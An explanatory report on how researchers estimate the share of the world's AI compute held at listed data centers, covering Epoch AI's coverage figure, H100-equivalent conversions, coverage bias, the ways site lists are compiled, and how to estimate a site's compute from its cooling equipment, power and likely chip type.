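# Estimating how much of the world's AI compute a set of data centers covers, and how gaps in coverage distort governance figures

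## What a coverage figure measures

AI data centers are buildings full of the specialized chips that train and run AI systems. No public register lists them all, so researchers compile their own lists and estimate the computing power, or "compute", at each site. A coverage figure is the share of the world's AI compute located at the sites on such a list. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put that share at 46% for its AI Data Centers database on December 3, 2026. It believes there is a 90% chance that the true share is between 30% and 79%.

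To get the 46%, Epoch AI adds up the compute of the AI chips at its listed sites and divides the sum by the world's total AI compute, which it estimates from chip sales. The sum is also an estimate, and the interval for the share runs from less than a third to nearly four-fifths. The list's share of all sites is probably a good deal lower than its share of compute, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest data centers first and expects to miss many under 100 megawatts.

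### Chips, servers and data centers

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialized for the large amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) also design AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. At full load, one chip draws roughly a kilowatt, similar to a microwave oven.

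A server is the machine that houses the chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Servers stand in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. One Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts this at about ten times the power a rack usually uses in a data center that doesn't run AI.

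Epoch AI's *Data centers* treats a data center as one or more buildings near each other that run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. "Near" means less than about 10 kilometers apart, as a rule of thumb, so a campus of eight buildings counts as one data center. At the end of November 2026, the database had 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electric power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.2 gigawatts. In all these figures, "compute" refers only to the AI chips, not to the ordinary processors in the same servers or any other computing on the same campus.

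Developers need these chips both to train a model and to serve it to users, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. That makes compute easier to regulate than software or ideas. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Regulators need a world total to apply some of these rules. For instance, under recent US licensing policy, exporters of Nvidia's H200 chip to China must show that the exports will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes testing this condition against global supply. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers policymakers its own count of Chinese compute,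 in case the US government has no credible one.

### H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that adding up units would tell a policymaker little. Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in H100e is the peak number of dense 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the same figure for an H100:

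H100e = (number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

"8-bit" is the format of the numbers in the calculation. Epoch AI chose it because the major AI laboratories now use it widely. "Dense" means that the figure excludes a shortcut called sparsity. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second with sparsity, and Epoch AI halves this figure because it is twice the rate that applies to most uses.

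Google's TPUv7 can perform roughly 4.6 × 10^15 operations per second, about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For a mixed fleet, the analyst converts each type of chip to H100e and adds the results.

Electric power can't replace this conversion, because chips differ in how much compute they deliver per watt. The New Carlisle data center, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, has 26% more IT power than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, yet Epoch AI credits it with 20% less compute (818,000 H100e against 1,019,000). H100e is also an imperfect measure, because it rates chips by their specifications. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

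### Sold, operational, owned and used

A statement such as "China has a tenth of the world's AI compute" can refer to at least four quantities.

Chips sold are those that vendors have delivered, and delivered compute is their total in H100e since some start date. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks chips that are ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on, and does not subtract retired chips. Vendors usually record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else.

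Operational compute is the H100e of chips installed and running at a given date. It trails delivered compute because assembly takes time and installation can take further weeks or months. The 46% is the sites' running compute as a share of a world total that starts from sales, so an analyst who doesn't allow for the delay will divide by too large a number and get too low a share.

Epoch AI defines ownership as control of the chips. When a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company. Its "China" category contains chips sold to companies based in mainland China, wherever the chips are located.

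Use means running workloads on the chips, which a user can do from another continent. Renting chips in another country through a cloud provider is called remote access.

These can differ widely. Suppose an American cloud company orders 100,000 H100s. Nvidia ships them to a server assembler in Taiwan and books the sale. The finished servers go to the cloud company's new data center in Malaysia. By December, 70,000 of the chips are running and 30,000 don't yet have power. A Chinese app developer rents 50,000 of the running chips, and the cloud company's staff in the United States use the other 20,000.

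| Quantity | Chips | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Sold (place of first delivery) | 100,000 | Taiwan |
| Operational | 70,000 | Malaysia |
| Owned | 100,000 | United States |
| Used | 50,000 | China |
| Used | 20,000 | United States |

China has none of these chips by sale, location or ownership, but half of them by use. Every row is correct. A Malaysian utility planning its grid needs the operational figure, while an American official estimating how large a model the Chinese developer could train needs the figure for use.

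Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute also differ depending on whether they count by owner or by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an estimate, based on customs and production records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The sources and periods differ, and the 5% figure leaves out chips smuggled past export controls, so the difference in definition doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, using one figure to answer a question about the other could produce an error of about a factor of two.

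The split between owners and users is even wider. A table of owners would show almost nothing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic 1.19 million. Google, by contrast, owned around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total, but Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million. The rest went to cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. The median estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX add up to about 6.1 million H100e, under a third of the roughly 20 million that Google's share implies for the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* likewise concludes that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere.

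The operator, who runs the building, may be neither the owner nor the user of the chips. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and recorded who ran each one or provided its cloud services. American companies ran or provided cloud services for 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment, which the researchers used as a stand-in for compute. The 48% is a rough figure because they could not identify an operator for over a third of the investment. They also point out that the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim legal authority over the same facility.

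### How a large list can mislead

In survey statistics, the sampling frame is the list, or the rule for making a list, from which the observed cases come. Here it is the set of data centers that a research group has found and chosen to include. The coverage share is the operational compute at those data centers divided by the estimated world total at the same date.

The University of Michigan's *Coverage error* describes several ways a survey's frame can be wrong. It may omit members of the population, as when nobody has reported a data center in Inner Mongolia. It may include things that do not belong, such as a large facility with no AI chips. It may also list one site twice, perhaps once under the developer's name for it and once under the cloud company's.

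Omissions barely distort percentages if they are spread evenly across groups. Coverage bias is the error in a figure that occurs when some groups are more fully listed than others. For example, a world might have 1 million H100e across three countries and two lists of its data centers. The compilers of the large list read country A's press closely but know little about the other two countries. The compilers of the small list found only a twentieth of the compute in each country.

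| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World (H100e) | 700,000 (70%) | 200,000 (20%) | 100,000 (10%) | |
| Large list | 480,000 (96%) | 15,000 (3%) | 5,000 (1%) | 50% |
| Small list | 35,000 (70%) | 10,000 (20%) | 5,000 (10%) | 5% |

The large list covers half the world's compute and still makes country B look like a bystander. The small list gets every share right. In general:

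share on the list = true share × (coverage within the group ÷ coverage overall)

The data cover 7.5% of country B's compute (15,000 of 200,000) but 50% of compute overall, so B's 20% share appears as 3%. The error depends only on the ratio between the two coverage rates, so raising both by the same factor would not change it.

A high coverage share limits the possible error. If someone knew only the large list and its 50% coverage, country A's true share could be anywhere from 48%, if the missing half lies entirely outside A, to 98%, if it lies entirely inside. The width of that range always equals the uncovered share. At 46% coverage it is 54 percentage points, which is too wide to settle most arguments about national standing without other evidence.

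Something similar happened with vaccination surveys in India in 2021. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys with the official record of how many adults had received a first dose. One used a non-random sample with a median of 25,000 respondents, and the other was a designed survey of about 2,700. Both overstated the vaccination rate, but the error averaged 37% in the large survey and 14% in the small one. The large survey also gave narrower confidence intervals, so it looked more precise.

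The parallel has limits. Even the larger survey reached only a tiny fraction of India's adults, whereas a list of data centers may cover half of all AI compute. A representative sample is also harder to draw from data centers than from people, because the sites differ so much in size. Colossus 2 accounts for about 8% of the IT power in Epoch AI's database, so a small random sample would give very different results depending on whether it included that site.

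Users of incomplete lists can mark where the gaps are. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted the growth of AI computing clusters by country from Epoch AI's data. They labeled the Chinese figures as lower bounds, citing limited coverage and the opacity of China's computing infrastructure, and left China out of a companion chart of planned expansion. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* recommends going further by adjusting the data or using other sources to offset the error. Chip sales and customs records can serve as those sources here. Compilers can also change which sites qualify for the list. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its coverage more balanced. Adding a modest data center in Malaysia raises the 46% coverage figure less than adding another giant one in Texas would, but it does more to correct the national shares.

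## How lists of AI data centers are compiled

There is no complete register of AI data centers because no law requires companies to list their sites in a central public register. Every list therefore depends on what operators volunteer and what compilers can collect, according to *About our Data*, Data Center Map's description of a commercial directory dating from 2007. Some companies are more open than others. Google, for example, publishes a directory of its data center locations, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that listings in general vary in completeness and accuracy.

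All such lists are purposive samples, meaning that the compilers choose sites by judgment, usually starting with the largest or best documented. In a random sample, every site has a known chance of selection, and a statistician can use those chances to estimate the whole from a part:

estimated world total = sum over sampled sites of (compute at the site ÷ chance of selecting that site)

In a probability sample, a site with a one-in-ten chance of selection represents ten sites. For a purposive list, nobody knows these chances. If a site has left no trace in news, permits or images, its chance is zero, and weighting can't correct for its absence. The list alone therefore can't give a world total or a margin of error for one, so Epoch AI takes its world total from chip sales. The wide interval around its 46% estimate reflects uncertainty about the inputs, not sampling error. The sum over a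 list gives a minimum for the world total, provided the compilers haven't overestimated the sites or counted chips that aren't running.

### The AI Data Centers database

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the first 13 sites in this database, all of them large and in the United States. The database had 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 99 by the end of November.

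Epoch AI finds most of the data centers it lists by looking through company announcements, news, social media posts, other organizations' databases and its own earlier list of GPU clusters. For example, the earlier list contained OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, and a data provider called Aterio had reported the Goodnight data center in Texas. The researchers learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times article.

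A lead often gives only a city or county, so the researchers then have to find the buildings. In the Mississippi case, they knew that some of the sites were in Madison County. They scanned satellite images of the county and found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings matched those at an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. When images don't show them the location, the researchers use AI tools to search for documents, and they often find the address in a construction permit.

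A search for one data center sometimes turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Finding sites this way is efficient, but it favors areas where the researchers are already looking.

Epoch AI relies on a combination of three visual signs to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

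- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside, around the building or on its roof. From above they look like rectangles with fans on top.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel machines in a row alongside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** In the United States this usually looks like a gray slab with electrical equipment and cables on top.

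Each of these signs can be missing or misleading. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Substations in China are often inside a rectangular building. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a substation next to a data center may serve something else. Ordinary satellite images also don't show the chips, so a building full of conventional cloud servers could be mistaken for an AI site unless documents or the owner's known plans indicate otherwise.

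The Federation also doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from images alone, since the buildings may be too generic to recognize without a known location. Epoch AI's examples are consistent with this, because its researchers searched a county after a tip, or the area around a site they already knew about. A data center that no one has mentioned in print could go unnoticed, particularly if it occupies part of an older building.

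As a rule of thumb, the database treats buildings within 10 kilometers of each other as one site, whether or not a network connects them. The buildings must also share an owner or operator, so the Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany are listed separately from Meta's. Merging or splitting campuses changes the number of sites and their ranking by size, but not total compute, as long as no building is counted twice.

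Epoch AI also limits the list, with some exceptions, to data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, because it wants facilities designed for AI. Many chips sold in recent years may have gone into older buildings. A world total based on sales includes those chips, but this rule leaves most of them off the list.

Compilers mostly prioritize the largest qualifying sites, but they set a lower size threshold outside the United States. This complicates comparisons of site sizes between countries, because a medium-sized site abroad may qualify when a similar American one does not.

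Planned data centers qualify only if construction has started and Epoch AI thinks they have a significant chance of completion. The database stores dated milestones for each site to distinguish planned data centers from running ones. This can require judgment. In the March 2026 entry for Abilene, for example, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but Epoch AI concluded that they might still be starting up because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two buildings.

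Some listed sites have incomplete records. In late November 2026, all 96 sites in the database had a country and a compute estimate, but only 86 had a named chip owner and 71 a named user. Epoch AI labels these names "confident", "likely" or "speculative". A table of compute by owner therefore has more missing data than a table by country from the same list.

### The GPU Clusters database

Epoch AI's earlier database, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), relied mainly on public disclosures and media reports. The researchers divided January 2019 to March 2025 into 12-day windows and ran the same Google searches in each, for terms such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster". Short windows keep recent news from crowding out older systems. The researchers also searched year by year for each country.

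The searches produced more than 20,000 web pages. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, extracted the name of every cluster on each page, along with any chip counts. After merging duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 possible clusters, which they checked by hand.

They then added systems from existing lists, including the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Top500 reports processor cores, so the researchers divided the core count by the number of cores per chip to work out how many AI chips a system had. They also used results from MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware, and gpulist.ai, where owners advertise GPUs for rent. Two Chinese-language analysts looked for systems in China and Hong Kong.

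To qualify, a cluster needed at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster when it began operating. For systems after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets a fixed minimum equal to 1,000 H100s. A facility of that size would use about 1.4 megawatts by the documentation's power formula, far less than the 100-megawatt sites that the newer database can miss.

Raw search results need a good deal of cleaning. Pilz and colleagues reduced their file as follows before analyzing it:

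| Step | Entries |
|---|---|
| Full file | 825 |
| Too small or otherwise outside the definition | −99 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Not clearly on a single site | −36 |
| Too uncertain | −15 |
| Planned | −113 |
| Remaining | 470 |

Possible duplicates and planned systems made up a quarter of the full file, so adding up every row would have overstated running compute. The researchers aimed to flag an entry as a possible duplicate only if they saw more than a 25% chance that it was one, so some of the 92 entries removed as possible duplicates were probably real, separate clusters.

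Upgrades can also cause double counting. When a cluster's performance rises by more than 20%, or its owner replaces most of the chips, Epoch AI creates a new record and links it to the old one. Unless users exclude the old record from the upgrade date onward, they may count the same chips twice.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on publicity. Owners of Nvidia-based clusters often announce them to attract customers or investors, but Google has little reason to publicize chips it deploys internally. Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Their search terms may have contributed slightly to the difference, since the terms included three Nvidia chips and no TPUs. The Top500 doesn't fill the gap, because participation is voluntary, the required test ties up an expensive machine, and Chinese owners stopped submitting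 systems in 2022.

The two databases therefore tend to find different sites. Satellite images and permits reveal large sites that their owners never described in detail, because a cloud company can't easily hide a field of chillers even if it keeps its chip counts secret. A university cluster of 2,000 GPUs in an existing building may appear in a press release and the Top500 but be too small for the newer database. GPU Clusters also includes systems from before 2024, but it is of limited use for current totals because Epoch AI last updated it in March 2026.

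The wording of a search can matter as much as the tool. Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 projects outside the United States by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Asking about every country gave small countries a better chance of being included than a search ordered by size would, and the researchers found projects in 123 countries. But the word "sovereign" probably favors projects that governments promote over ordinary commercial data centers. The list also includes planned projects and may count several facilities as one project.

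### Surveys of cloud regions

Researchers at Oxford and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) use a different unit, the cloud region, which is an area where a cloud company offers services from one or more data centers. Their method, described in *The geography of AI compute*, covers nine providers that together account for over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. They check each provider's website and customer interface and record which AI chips customers can rent in each region.

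A 2023 pilot with six providers identified 187 regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced AI systems, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The OECD has since automated data collection and now counts availability zones, the smaller units within regions.

*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a global census that sorts countries into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" have enough infrastructure to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" can mostly just deploy it, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful AI compute.

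A list compiled from cloud providers' menus of regions has a clear rule for inclusion, and each menu is a nearly complete list of what that provider rents to the public. Planned regions are rarely counted by mistake, because customers can't yet rent anything there. The serious omissions are private clusters and government facilities. A building that two providers use will also be listed twice.

The surveys count a region with a few dozen H100s the same as one with 100,000, so adding up regions doesn't give a coverage share. The surveys can still reveal gaps in other lists. If a provider rents out H100s in a country where Epoch AI lists no site, that country has AI compute missing from Epoch AI's database.

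### Mandatory reporting

Governments can require operators to disclose information that researchers can't get. The European Union requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy and water use to a European database. In principle, this rule covers even a cluster of a few hundred modern chips, if other IT equipment in the building brings the total to 500 kilowatts.

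But outsiders can't use the database as a list of sites. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) lists the figures the rules make public: the number of data centers, their distribution by size, and averages for measures such as energy efficiency and water use. These are totals or averages for each country and the EU, and none concerns AI chips. After the European Commission raised concerns about commercial confidentiality, Charis Papaevangelou submitted a narrower request for data on individual facilities without their names. Even if the Commission granted it, researchers would have trouble matching anonymous records to known AI sites.

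Reporting is also incomplete, so coverage still has to be estimated even where the law requires reporting. The Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (July 2025) compares the number of data centers that reported in each member state in the first round with an estimate of how many exist. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round.

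The United States is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, its energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), announced three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center. A company with 20 sites could report on only one, so the pilots help to test a questionnaire but don't produce a list of data centers. Kearney reported for Reuters that the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, called data centers a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into".

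On November 27, 2026, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a full annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the expected number of filers at 1,400. The proposal is open for public comment until January 26, 2027, so the survey has no data yet.

*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the proposed US survey of data center electricity use would define a facility broadly. The definition covers separate buildings and clearly marked areas within buildings, along with their cooling and backup power. It also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, so the agency would need to avoid counting both a campus and its buildings. Many of the facilities would have few or no AI chips, and researchers would still have to identify the AI sites.

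Electric utilities may become another source. 商傳媒 also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers using 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads. Such a register could reveal large data centers that the press has not covered, though it would presumably also include factories and other heavy users.

### Commercial directories

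Companies that sell data about data centers have much longer lists. Data Center Map has 13,525 listings, more than a hundred times as many as Epoch AI's database, from 3,515 operators. Operators can add their own listings and use the directory to advertise. The company also monitors other databases, accepts tips from users and looks for missing operators itself. A data center needs only ten cabinets to qualify.

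This breadth makes the directory a good source of leads but a poor measure of AI compute. It mainly covers companies that rent out space or cloud services, along with some cryptocurrency miners and hyperscalers. It has more limited coverage of government data centers and those that companies run for themselves. Only 5,010 listings, or 37%, give a power capacity, and most of the facilities may have no AI chips.

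Counting listings would also overstate the number of data centers, because a campus can be listed separately from the data centers on it. Four data centers on one campus may therefore produce five listings. Since the end of 2025, Data Center Map has used a separate count of unique facilities to avoid this. The directory also includes land held for future use, planned sites and sites under construction. Data Center Map warns that these status labels are only indicative, because changes of status are hard to track.

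Company announcements can give opening dates that turn out to be too early. In October 2024, Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, said that its Ajman data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists checked satellite images and found that the roof was still unfinished in November 2025. By then, Khazna had postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026. A list that relied on the original announcement would have counted the site as running more than a year too early.

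More specialized databases focus on AI but may draw boundaries differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells a data center model, for Google's cluster around Columbus, Ohio. The cluster includes several campuses with a total capacity of more than 1 gigawatt, about 500 megawatts of which serve AI. Counting the whole cluster as AI compute would roughly double the true figure. Combining this list with Epoch AI's might also result in counting a campus twice, once by itself and once as part of the cluster.

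### Why overlapping lists don't reveal the total

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the size of a population from two incomplete lists, using a method called capture-recapture:

estimated number of sites = (sites on list 1 × sites on list 2) ÷ sites on both

Suppose one list has 100 data centers, another has 60, and 30 are on both. Half of the data centers on the second list are also on the first, which suggests that the first list covers about half of all data centers, so the estimated total is 200. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other.

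The lists of AI data centers don't meet that condition. Epoch AI used GPU Clusters to find sites for its newer database, and Pilz and colleagues took a few entries from the project behind the list of 775. The compilers also read much of the same news, and the largest sites attract everyone's attention. These connections increase the overlap between lists. If 50 sites in the example were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 120, even if the true number were still 200.

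A register based on electricity connections would depend less on press coverage. If the US survey goes ahead and researchers gain access to its individual records, they could directly count the US facilities with AI chips that are missing from Epoch AI's list.

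## Estimating the compute at a single data center

Researchers usually have to estimate the compute in a data center without a published chip count. They often start with the cooling equipment outside. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, calls cooling "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

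The researchers usually estimate cooling capacity from images, electric power from cooling capacity, the number of chips from power, and H100e from the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for each step.

### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building that can remove 200 megawatts of heat can run roughly 200 megawatts of equipment. In a modern AI data center, liquid carries the heat away from the chips and passes it to water, which takes it out of the computer rooms.

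Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers are the two kinds of equipment that commonly release the heat outdoors. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator and blows outside air over its coils. From above, it looks like a long box with many small fans. A cooling tower cools water by letting some of it evaporate, and has a few very wide fans. At OpenAI's Abilene site, Epoch AI saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and recognized them as air-cooled chillers.

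Counting fans requires images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less. The free Sentinel-2 images that researchers use to follow construction have ten-meter pixels, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These images can show a new building but not the fans beside it.

To estimate the capacity of each unit, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. The model for air-cooled chillers predicts capacity from the number of fans. A separate model covers cooling towers. The first formula is then:

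IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. It is a little more than 1.

Many documents give the power of the whole facility, including cooling, rather than of the IT equipment alone. Epoch AI converts between the two using peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Its default PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, so mistaking facility power for IT power would overstate the compute by 20% to 40%. Metered electricity use would instead lead to an underestimate, because data centers typically draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

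Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a check on the cooling model. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these details. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons per minute, so the permit implies 211.7 megawatts, which differs from the model's figure by less than 1%.

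This match confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building at the site. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by any overhead between 1 and 1.2 would give more than twice that. Spare towers might explain part of the difference. The researchers evidently didn't apply the formula mechanically, and they also had regulatory filings to draw on.

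Backup generators can also help to check a data center's power. Data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists how many there are and their size. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers, where generator capacity can be far below peak power.

Substations can also help in estimating a data center's power capacity. The Federation of American Scientists compared two substations of similar size at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis built by the AI developer xAI. The local utility had announced a capacity of 150 megawatts for one, so the other probably had about the same. The utility later announced another 150 megawatts for the site, which was consistent with this estimate.

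### From power to chips

An AI chip's product specifications usually give its own power draw, but the chip also needs a server and a network around it. Epoch AI accounts for these with two factors:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. The IT overhead accounts for equipment outside the AI servers, such as networking and storage, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chips. For Nvidia servers, the researchers calculate the server overhead from data sheets. For other servers, they use 1.74 for the two overheads combined, a figure taken from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72.

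The last step multiplies the number of chips by the H100e of one chip.

The table below applies the combined factor of 1.74 to a hypothetical site with 200 megawatts of IT power, first with GB200-generation chips and then with H100s. A real estimate for H100s would use the overhead of H100 servers.

| | GB200 generation | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one chip | 1,200 W | 700 W |
| IT power per chip, with overheads | 2,088 W | 1,218 W |
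| Chips in 200 MW | about 96,000 | about 164,000 |
| H100e per chip | about 2.5 | 1 |
| Compute | about 240,000 H100e | about 164,000 H100e |

The building can power far more H100s than GB200s, but it would have nearly 50% more compute with GB200s. So even a perfect power estimate leaves a large uncertainty about compute if nobody knows which chips are inside.

The first phase of xAI's Colossus 2 was close to this example. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) used satellite images to count 119 air-cooled chillers as of August 22, 2025. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 megawatts.

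SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later disclosed in a stock market filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets the 210 megawatts as the power of the AI servers and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 megawatts of IT power. The chips come to 278,000 H100e. An estimate based only on the chillers and the illustrative calculation above would have been about 14% too low. The test wasn't entirely blind, because Elon Musk, who runs the company, had posted about the site's chips earlier.

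Estimates of cooling capacity can also conflict with a company's statements. Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware) reported that satellite images suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling.

When a company does disclose a chip count, the unit may be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so the 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack make up 36 superchips. Epoch AI has found that when industry sources write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading this as 50,000 superchips would double the estimate of the site's compute, so Epoch compares several sources to work out the most likely meaning.

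### Guessing the chip type

For each group of chips in the database, Epoch AI records whether the type and the number come from a "Company disclosure" or an "Estimate". When no company has disclosed the type, the researchers infer it from the chips the owner was acquiring one quarter before the building opened, to allow for the delay between sale and operation. If a Google building opens in the first quarter of 2026, for example, they assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, TPUv6e and TPUv7. For a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025, they assume Nvidia B200s.

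At Omaha, these assumptions affect the estimate more than anything in the satellite images. Epoch AI assigns the same power to each of the five existing and planned buildings but assumes that the later ones have newer chips. The table shows what each building adds to the site's total.

| Building | Estimated opening | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
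| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 (planned) | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 (planned) | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The fifth building is expected to have ten times the compute of the first. If Google filled Building 3 with chips from an earlier generation, or has since replaced the chips in Building 1, the total of 199,000 H100e for the three existing buildings would be wrong, and the error would not be visible from above.

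The owner's identity doesn't settle which chips a data center holds either. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the Chip Owners database estimates that Google and Amazon each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, so some of their buildings must hold Nvidia GPUs even though both companies design their own chips. Google's chips have also begun to appear outside its own data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 of its TPUv7s at a site called Anthropic Lake Mariner. The ownership figures for xAI and Amazon are partly based on the data center estimates, so the researchers avoid circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of those figures to guess chip types.

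The equipment outside a building sometimes suggests which chips are inside. At Abilene, the later buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI concluded that they probably hold the same number of servers, each using slightly more power, which fits Nvidia's newer B300. Nvidia was also selling more B300s by then. Confusing the B300 with the B200 would hardly affect the total, because the two chips have about the same H100e value in the database.

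Elsewhere the effect can be large. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimate of the site's IT power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. The researchers had assumed that the site held about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They now think it has only 23,000 of them, along with two other types of Huawei chip and 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s. They also revised their estimate for Huawei's Horinger site that day, though by less.

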